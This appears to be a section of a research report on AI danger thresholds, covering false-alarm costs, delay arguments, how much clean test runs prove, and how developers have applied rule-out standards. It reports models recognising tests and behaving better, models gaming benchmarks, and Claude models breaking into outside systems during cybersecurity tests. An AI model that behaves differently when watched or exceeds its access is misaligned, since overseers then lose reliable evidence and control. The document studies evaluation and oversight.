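The first harm from a false alarm is delay. Kaivanto quotes two sources who argue that regulators underrate it. Castro and McLaughlin, in a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued that "speculative concerns" should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Adam Thierer, who popularized the idea of "permissionless innovation", would allow experiments with new technology by default unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and would have society deal with any problems later. He therefore assumes that the problems will be reversible, an assumption that Arrow and Fisher drop in their argument.

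The second cost arises if only some developers stop. Anterola and colleagues note that a company with weak or unverifiable thresholds pressures the others to match it. Kaivanto cites models of technology races in which developers skimp on safety to improve their chances of winning. If a careful company pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the restriction may increase the danger it was meant to reduce. This risk raises the best threshold for imposing the restriction, as does any hazard that a restriction creates.

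Critics of a trigger should not count both of these costs in full. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, but the public still gets the benefits of AI almost on time. The benefits come late if all the companies pause together, but then none of them falls behind.

The third cost is that people may take the next alarm less seriously. Even a slight effect could matter, because it is multiplied by the cost of a miss. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit in delay and a miss costs 100. If the false alarm makes people 1 percent less likely to act on one later, genuine alarm, that adds 1 percent of 100 units, or 1 unit, and doubles the false alarm's cost. If it makes them 5 percent less likely to act, its cost rises to 6 units and the cost ratio falls from 100 to about 17. In the previous section's example, that would raise the best threshold from 0.17 to about 1.07 and reduce the false-alarm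 rate from 43 to 14 percent. The 1 and 5 percent figures are illustrative, and the real effect could be zero.

A case at Anthropic shows how people can come to discount a trigger. One of the company's thresholds applies to models that would significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that many existing models already met this description if it was read literally. The company said the literal reading did not match the risk it was worried about, concluded that its new model had not passed the threshold, and expected to revise the wording. It may well have been right about the risk. But once staff have dismissed one trigger as a false alarm, they will probably find it easier to dismiss the next.

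### How much risk the benefits could justify

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the formal case that delay costs lives. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, could lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. The average person could then expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of 40. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

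(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97 percent. If the technology added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. If waiting makes the launch safer, the question is how long to wait. Bostrom's basic model has 1 person in 40 dying each year before the launch, so to be worthwhile, another year of waiting has to raise the chance of success by at least 2.5 percent of its current value. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. When the risk is 50 percent, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, well above the required gain. When the risk is 20 percent, the chance rises only from 80 to 82 percent, and waiting stops being worthwhile. It would take almost nine years for the risk to fall from 50 to 20 percent.

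The assumed death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high for short delays, though. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population each year, because most people alive today are far from the end of their lives. At that rate, it would be worth waiting until the risk had fallen to about 7 percent.

When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best launch time depends on the results instead of a fixed date. The developer launches soon if the system passes and keeps working on it if it fails. In many of the scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of months or a few years after the system exists, since safety research should progress fastest with a real system to study. So even a model built around the harm from delay supports something like an escalation trigger.

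In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. In the model, society can adopt an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest risk worth taking, shown in the table, depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. At a value of 1, each doubling of income is worth the same. At 2 or more, the total benefit from extra income has a limit.

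| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At the higher values, even infinite income would not justify a 10 percent risk. A longer life justifies much more risk, because a gain in survival directly offsets a risk of death, while extra income is worth less and less as people get richer.

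Jones's cautious results are hard to combine with the argument of Gollier and co-authors. For the utility functions Jones uses, the condition on prudence in Gollier and co-authors' argument holds only if risk aversion is 1 or less, while Jones's results favor caution about growth when it is 2 or more. Anyone using both arguments would need a different condition for one of them.

### Where the two sides part

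People who think irreversible harm matters most can accept much of this arithmetic. They argue that extinction would end the benefits that a delay would mostly just postpone, along with every later chance to correct the mistake. Those who stress the harm from delay reply that people who die while waiting cannot get the benefits later. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely catastrophe is, how reversible a delay is, and how much to value future lives.

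Small differences in the probability of extinction can reverse the conclusion. In a simpler version of Jones's model, with risk aversion of 1, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction overall if the risk is 1 percent per year. If the risk is 2 percent per year, society should not start. In Bostrom's model, it is also best never to launch if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research hardly reduces it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe something close to this about superintelligence, and they want a global ban on developing it.

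Advanced AI might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases or war, so delaying it could leave them more exposed. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and tends to increase it otherwise.

How reversible a delay is depends on its length and on who takes part. If every developer paused for a month, and AI would otherwise have prevented nearly all deaths in that month, about 5 million people would die because of the pause, or roughly 0.06 percent of those alive today. Even someone who cares only about existing people should therefore accept the pause if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. A false alarm that holds back one model for a month would do far less harm, since it would hardly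 delay the whole field. People who care only about existing people and those who also care about future generations would disagree much more about a restriction that could last for decades, and some restrictions stay in place after the reasons for them are gone.

Whether future lives are counted makes the largest difference. Bostrom's 2026 calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately leaves out people who do not exist yet. In 2003, Bostrom counted them and concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. A critic in the online discussion of the 2026 paper expected people to cite it as support for acceleration, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that its perspective could be one part of a fuller moral view.

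However, counting future people can justify accepting more risk as well as less. When Jones gives the future more weight, the highest acceptable risk for infinite income falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at a risk aversion of 2. But if the AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every future generation would live longer. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. People who think extinction is worse should accept less risk than Jones's figures suggest.

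False alarms and misses also affect people differently. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to favor an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people would, and Jones finds that poorer people have more reason to gamble on growth. A cost ratio that suits a wealthy company's staff may not suit everyone their decision affects.

### Why an infinite cost breaks the calculation

Some people refuse to make these trade-offs. Kaivanto uses the psychologists' term "protected values" for things a person would not give up for any amount of something else. A protected value acts like an infinite cost in the threshold formula, which leads to one of the corner solutions described earlier, where the test result doesn't matter.

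The calculation fails when both options carry some chance of the infinite loss. Suppose releasing a model has a 5 percent chance of leading to extinction, while restricting it has a 1 percent chance because a careless rival could take the lead. Both expected losses are infinite, so the formula can't rank the options, even though restricting the model is safer. Decision theorists exclude such cases with the continuity axiom, which requires that for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Someone who treats extinction as an infinite loss violates this axiom, because they consider any gamble that includes extinction worse than an ordinary loss.

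A defender of strong precaution can reply that the rule was never meant to be a calculation. Kaivanto quotes the Wingspread Statement of 1998, in which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists called for precaution before science has fully established cause and effect. They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In 2002, Brent Blackwelder, president of Friends of the Earth, went further in testimony to a US Senate committee and called for blocking risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur." Neither statement requires anyone to estimate how bad a catastrophe would be. But taken literally, Blackwelder's standard requires certainty, which AI tests cannot provide and courts do not require even for a criminal conviction.

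One could also reply that the finite numbers are no more trustworthy. Kaivanto concedes that protected values at least give clear recommendations to a group that shares them. But a group with the opposite protected value gets an equally clear recommendation to do the reverse.

Thresholds can be cautious without treating misses as infinitely harmful, though. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with a safety margin to allow for errors in estimating and reducing risk. People can debate whether a given margin justifies the extra false alarms. In the previous section's example, a margin that raised the cost ratio from 10 to 100 would catch more dangerous models but flag over four times as many harmless ones.

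## How much AI tests can reveal

A safety margin moves the threshold but does not improve the test. The worked examples assumed a danger test with a d′ of 2, and it is hard to say whether real AI tests come close. Calculating d′ requires both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. To measure the hit rate, a developer needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Instead, they often report that the model being tested did nothing dangerous in a given number of attempts.

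### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts, and that the prompts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. The chance that n prompts all produce harmless answers is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

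If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures puts the rate below 0.57 percent, or one in 174. A chatbot that received a million such requests a day could still give up to about 5,700 harmful answers.

Clean runs are also common when the rate of harmful answers is low but not negligible. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent would have a 59 percent chance of giving no harmful answers across all 520 prompts. Lowering that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts.

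The 3/n rule covers only runs with no failures. In a 2026 conference paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the general case as a one-sided test. The tester first picks an unacceptable success rate, then concludes that the ability is absent only if a model with that rate would be unlikely to succeed as few times as the tested model did. "Absent" here means that the model's success rate is below the chosen rate, though it may not be zero. If the unacceptable rate is 1 percent and the tester accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly clearing a model, the tester can clear a model that has no successes in 299 trials, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628.

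The longer versions are useful because the shortest one often fails to clear harmless models. A model with a success rate of 0.5 percent, half the unacceptable rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a success.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results came from evaluations too small to support the accompanying policy claims. For example, fifty attempts with no successes are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8 percent, so they cannot support a claim that the rate is below 1 percent. The models in those evaluations may well have been harmless.

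Testers can save effort by checking after each attempt whether they have enough evidence to stop. In a sequential probability ratio test, they update a likelihood ratio that compares two success rates, say 1 percent for a dangerous model and 0.1 percent for an acceptable one. Each failed attempt multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. They declare the ability absent once the ratio falls below 1/19 and present once it rises above 19, which keeps both error rates to about 5 percent. A run with no successes ends after 326 attempts, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes 628.

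Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the model lacks the ability. Testers have to choose the stopping rule beforehand, because anyone who stops an ordinary test whenever the results look good will clear too many models. They also need a stricter standard for each ability if they test many at once.

### Where more prompts stop helping

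A 40 percent saving makes little difference when the harm is very rare. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves or doubles the odds of danger, and compares a worrying harm rate with an acceptable rate half as high. The table shows how much evidence a clean run of 520 prompts provides. Its last column uses the earlier example, with a base rate of 5 percent and a cost ratio of 100, where a clean result clears a model only if it brings the likelihood ratio below 0.19.

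| Worrying harm rate | Evidence from 520 clean prompts | Factor by which the odds of danger fall | Clean prompts needed to clear the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits | 14 | 330 |
| 0.5% | 1.9 bits | 3.7 | 660 |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits | 1.3 | 3,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits | 1.03 | 33,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits | 1.003 | 330,000 |

If a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts, it should produce about five in 520 prompts, so seeing none would be surprising. If the rate is 0.01 percent, it should produce an average of 0.05, and an acceptable model half of that. Testers are then almost certain to see no harmful answers from either model, so they learn very little about which kind they have.

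Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can move the odds, within a given budget, the evidential ceiling of a test. For clean runs it implies a boundary:

lowest harm rate that a clean run can rule out ≈ −ln(τ) / [N × (1 − r)]

N is the largest feasible number of independent prompts, r is the acceptable rate as a share of the worrying one, and τ is the likelihood ratio that a clean run has to reach. With 100,000 prompts and r at one half, a clean run can halve the odds of danger only if the harm is more common than about one in 72,000 prompts. To reach the stricter ratio of 0.19, the harm must be more common than about one in 30,000. If it is rarer than that, no clean run within the budget can reach the ratio, however varied the prompts are.

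Developers can't get around the boundary by rescoring or combining the same results, because doing so adds no information. They can instead count milder warning signs as failures, because these occur more often. Kaur does not claim that help with biological or chemical weapons falls below the boundary, since nobody has reliable rates for it. But if a harm might be that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks for it and rely on other kinds of evidence.

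An observed failure is not always stronger evidence than a clean run. If the worrying rate is 1 percent, one harmful answer in 520 prompts favors the acceptable rate, because a model failing at the worrying rate would be expected to give about five. But many capability thresholds depend on whether the model can produce an output at all. A failure that testers can reproduce proves that it can, while no number of clean runs can prove that it can't.

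### Better tests instead of longer ones

The boundary is lower for tests that better separate dangerous models from acceptable ones. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that draws out harmful behavior from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 10/90, or 0.11, which is enough to clear the model in the example. At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to a fixed set of prompts to provide as much evidence.

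If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, its hit rate is still 90 percent, but its d′ falls from 2.56 to about 0.25, and five clean campaigns provide less evidence than one did before. These rates are illustrative, but they show why an attack's success rate, which red teams often report, is a poor measure of a safety test.

The false-alarm rate is harder to measure than the hit rate. A developer can train a model to have a dangerous ability and use it as a positive control, but measuring false alarms requires models known to be acceptable. If nobody can estimate the false-alarm rate, Kaur suggests using an upper limit on it, which is the cautious choice.

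### If the trials are not independent

A budget of 100,000 prompts means 100,000 independent trials, which are much scarcer than the hundreds of millions of transcripts a company may be able to search. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the 3/n rule would give a limit of roughly 2 percent instead of 0.57 percent. If the results within each template were perfectly correlated, the prompts would be equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and the limit would be around 14 percent.

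The same problem affects expert campaigns. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial requires a different expert who shares no information with the first.

Developers' reports can make the number of trials hard to work out. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive one response at a time, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published figures. Kaur reviewed nine such documents and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none of the documents gave the correlations.

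Even when trials are independent, their results apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The benchmark prompts may be more like those of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts for comparison.

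### Inability or a weak test

A failed attempt may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers did not get it to use one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps:

1. Specify the risk to measure.
2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one.
3. Elicit the model's best performance on it.
4. Extrapolate from the result to real use.

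Testers can't, for instance, watch an amateur build a biological weapon, so they need proxies. They can instead check whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. But a high score may be a false alarm if laboratory work is the real obstacle, and a low score may be a miss if the testers used poor prompts or gave the model too few tools.

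Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper limit on how badly a model will score on a measure of risk in actual use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists upper limits on capabilities among the things that evaluations cannot establish. Much of the disagreement is about whether testers can get close to the model's best performance. If they did, a failure is good evidence that the model can't do the task, but if someone could get much better results with another month of work, the test gives only a lower limit on what the model can do.

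When a model never completes a task, testers can sometimes learn more by breaking the task into steps, as *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) recommends. Suppose a task has five steps and the model passes each one 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would then complete the whole task in about 0.24 percent of attempts, and testers would need over 1,200 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a single success. Testing the steps separately would reveal the same ability within a few dozen attempts.

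### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. Suppose one in five dangerous models recognizes the campaign with the 90 percent hit rate and acts exactly like an acceptable model. The hit rate falls to 74 percent, and the likelihood ratio of a clean result rises from 0.11 to 0.29, too high to clear the model in the example. Repeating the campaign can't bring the ratio below 0.2, no matter how many clean results it produces, because the one in five that hide every time produce clean results as often as acceptable models do. Kaur makes the general point that this strategy limits the total information testers can get from all the tests a model recognizes.

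Anthropic's 2026 results show the problem on a modest scale. According to Upstox, Claude Opus 4.6 explicitly reasoned about whether it was being tested and then usually complied more with safety expectations, which Anthropic called a "moderate effect". For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported some concerning hints that the model recognized tests and reasoned about how it would be graded. The effects on its behavior appeared modest, but the company considered them "trends worth watching".

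Counting a model's remarks about being tested is not a reliable way to measure how often it recognizes tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that such remarks were about 30 percent more common than with Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals, and new ways of phrasing them, than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. But clear cases of recognition appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios, which matter most for a trigger against catastrophe. A model could also recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that awareness of tests may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that its models may have stronger hidden abilities.

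Training can similarly make a test less informative. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret because training may have taught the models to game them. Cotra adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control.

### How gaps in testing delay detection

Developers test a series of increasingly capable AI models, so later tests may reveal a danger that earlier ones missed. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how long this takes. It places danger on a single scale, with tests for different levels. It assumes that an AI model always fails tests for levels above its own, so the highest level at which it passes a test is a lower limit on how dangerous it is.

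Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, the rate at which its tests detect danger. If the sensitivity is a constant k and a model is a distance g past the threshold, then

chance that the tests miss the crossing = e^(−k × g)

Tests will almost certainly miss a model that is barely past the threshold. With a sensitivity of 2 per unit, the chance of detecting the crossing reaches 50 percent when the model is 0.35 units past the threshold and 95 percent at 1.5 units. If no tests cover the first unit above the threshold, these distances grow to 1.35 and 2.5 units. Faster progress shortens the delay in months, but the model is just as far past the threshold when the tests detect the crossing.

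Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the current level of AI with tests for more severe dangers, which limit how late a detection can be. They identify uncertainty about how capabilities will grow and competition between developers as two obstacles. Either can keep good tests from being built or keep people from acting on the results. They assume that no test overstates an AI system's danger, so their model covers only misses. They also acknowledge that the tests' sensitivities are hard to estimate. Two years later, Kaur's positive controls offered a way to measure them.

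A delay of this kind may have occurred in 2026. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August report with access to extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On November 10, almost four months later, Anthropic declared that its threshold for faster AI research had been met.

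The blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell stronger ones apart. A saturated test can show that a model has passed the level the test measures, but not by how much.

Staff surveys are one alternative to tests, but they can also be uninformative. Anthropic used one in February to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to automate research. In a May review, METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests of the model.

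A gap can also be a set of records that nobody has searched. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and, in July 2026, disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed some transcripts, and that staff found a fourth incident in them in August, seven months after it happened. A second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

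The four known incidents are a rough positive control for the second search. But if a search catches all four, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it finds at least 47 percent of such incidents. Even that assumes the four are independent and typical, and they may not be, because all of them happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

### Would the tests notice a higher risk?

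The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought "low" was probably right, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

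The reviewers doubted the hit rate of Anthropic's assessment. If it would probably have returned "low" for a dangerous model too, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change anyone's estimate. The review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is weaker evidence than METR's November study. But the internal version included examples that the public one did not, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

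An earlier review, METR (2026), raised a similar concern. It disagreed with Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. The tests had missed some misbehavior, and the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened them.

Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the "low" estimate mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that confidence in such arguments should fall as test results approach a danger threshold. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

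## Which way to lean when the evidence is inconclusive

When a test can neither confirm nor exclude a danger, the trigger's default determines whether the developer applies stronger safeguards. A rule-in standard requires them only if the evidence shows that the danger is present, while a rule-out standard requires them unless the evidence shows that the danger is absent.

Suppose a developer runs the 299-trial test described earlier, in which a success rate of 1 percent is unacceptable and a 5 percent risk of error is acceptable. The developer can rule the ability out only if the model never succeeds. To show that the rate is above 1 percent with the same risk of error, the developer needs to see at least seven successes. If the model succeeds three times, neither conclusion follows, and the developer would restrict the model under a rule-out standard but not under a rule-in standard.

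### The costs behind each default

Both defaults amount to thresholds on the probability of danger. The threshold that minimizes expected cost is 1 / (1 + cost ratio), where the cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. A developer who waits for a 95 percent probability of danger before restricting a model therefore acts as if a false alarm cost 19 times as much as a miss. One who restricts every model unless the probability is below 1 percent acts as if a miss cost 99 times as much as a false alarm.

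In the earlier example, with a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 5 percent, the first developer misses 97 percent of the dangerous models and almost never restricts a harmless one. The second misses 3 percent and restricts 43 percent of the harmless ones. The two developers would make different decisions about roughly 94 percent of dangerous models, so for nearly every dangerous model the outcome depends on the default.

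A rule-in standard can still be right when the response is drastic and hard to undo, such as permanently abandoning a model, but it is very hard to defend when the response is a low-burden safeguard against a severe harm.

The rule-out standard needs a test that can clear harmless models. If no affordable test can bring the probability of danger below 1 percent, the developer restricts every model, whatever the test results. On a ladder, the problem can spread upward, because a developer who can't rule out the danger on one rung may not be able to rule it out on the next.

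### How AI developers have chosen

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in October 2024, set a rule-out standard. Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. Otherwise, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and confirm that the model did not need even stricter ones.

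Anthropic applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not determined whether the model was past its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but it began preparing them anyway because it expected later models to need them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

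The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons information. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls in place. One limits how fast data can leave its secure computers, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights, the very large files that contain what the model has learned. The company expected a moderate increase in computing costs and an occasional blocked question from a legitimate user. Both are minor compared with a biological attack, so Opus 4 was an easy case for the rule-out standard. Anthropic also ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards, so it had to move up only one level.

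Nine months later, the evidence on biological weapons was still inconclusive. When it announced version 3 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

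Anthropic kept the safeguards in place. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that it could not make a strong case while it was uncertain itself. Evidence that was enough for Anthropic to take precautions was too weak to convince its competitors, who would have faced burdens of their own.

The threshold for automated AI research raised similar difficulties. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. METR found that the conclusion rested mainly on the staff survey described earlier, which covered 16 people, because most of the relevant tests had saturated. Anthropic still published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised for every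 model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

In findings published in 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capability for chemical and biological weapons but judged that it did not reach the CB-2 threshold. CB-1 covers models that would significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team needs to develop new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. Anthropic called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and believed that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

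Anthropic introduced protections against both dangers despite the negative finding on CB-2. It reached the same split finding for the later Mythos 5.1, and gave direct access to that model only to vetted people and organizations. The CB-2 finding therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic saw a need for precautions. The finding still matters because the company can drop precautions at its own discretion when no trigger requires them.

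OpenAI has made similar choices. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm. Its restrictions on Astra in August 2026 followed the same rule-out standard. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves a margin before its critical levels by giving its early-warning tests an "alert threshold". A model that passes this threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the threshold for cyberattacks in 2025 without reaching the critical level.

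### Why a threshold for an end state may stay silent

The Mythos 5 findings prompted an argument in June 2026 that thresholds like CB-2 are biased toward a finding of "not crossed". CB-2 describes an end state in which a team has used the model to design a weapon, check that it works, formulate it and spread it. Proving that a model has crossed the threshold requires evidence about nearly the whole chain, and running the whole chain as a test would be grossly unethical. But a company can conclude that the model has not crossed it by pointing to just one step that is missing or uncertain. Indirect evidence can therefore always look suggestive but insufficient, even to people acting in good faith.

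A company that requires testers to demonstrate every step can miss many dangerous models, even when its tests of each step are fairly good. Suppose a dangerous model can do all four steps, and testers have an independent 90 percent chance of demonstrating each. They will demonstrate all four only 66 percent of the time. If the chance for each step is 70 percent, they will do so only 24 percent of the time, and the company will miss about three in four such models.

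A missing step can also justify a negative finding, because the weapon can't be built if the model can't help with a necessary step and nobody else can supply it. The bias comes from counting a step as missing when the tests merely failed to show that the model could do it. A company could reduce the bias by reporting, for each step, whether its tests were inconclusive or showed that the model couldn't do it.

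The argument also doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5. A rule that requires proof of every step in effect has a high threshold, and it produces few false alarms. Whether the threshold is too high depends on what happens when it is crossed. Requiring proof of most steps might be reasonable before permanently banning a model, but it is far too strict for a decision to improve screening of biology questions.

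### Warning levels below the main threshold

The proposed remedy keeps thresholds like CB-2 as red lines and adds warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something a company can measure, such as how much faster people finish a laboratory task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct its work. The company would set the levels, and the response to each, before testing. Partial evidence would then count in favor of escalation, and a company that did nothing would have to explain why.

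Warning levels also produce more false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, suppose the main threshold is a score of 1.32, which catches 38 dangerous models and also flags 89 harmless ones. Adding a warning level at 0.17 flags about 11 more dangerous models and 322 more harmless ones, or about 30 extra false alarms for each extra hit. This is better than having no warning level only if the milder response prevents at least 30 times as much harm in a dangerous model as it causes in a harmless one. The ratio has to be 100 to justify a level as low as 0.17 rather than one between 0.17 and 1.32.

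Extra logging or another round of tests could easily meet that condition. Blocking users' questions does more harm. Anthropic was concerned about biological misuse, so it routed a wide range of biology questions from Fable 5, released alongside Mythos 5, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range "sometimes comically" broad. Getting an answer from a weaker model does little harm to one student, but biologists ask a great many questions, and any estimate of the harm from a false alarm has to include all of them.

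Anthropic has used warning levels before. Its first policy required stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint in October 2024, so reaching it now leads to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3. In the current policy, it acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding responses, might also make sense for automated AI research, but it does not set any.

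The first policy also required Anthropic to design its tests with a margin, so that they would raise the alarm while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of the danger. Anthropic reassessed its models at least once per fourfold increase, so this margin would have given it at least one warning before a model became dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict how far away a danger was. Version 2 of the policy replaced the sixfold margin with a general duty to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the test results.

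The admission exposes a weakness in any numerical margin. A margin of six times the scale is useful only if the developer knows how abilities grow with scale. Without that knowledge, the number is a guess that seems more precise than it is. A rough margin may still be better than none, since having no margin amounts to guessing that the right margin is zero. A developer also has to widen the margin when progress speeds up, because if the pace doubles, a margin that used to give six months' warning gives three.

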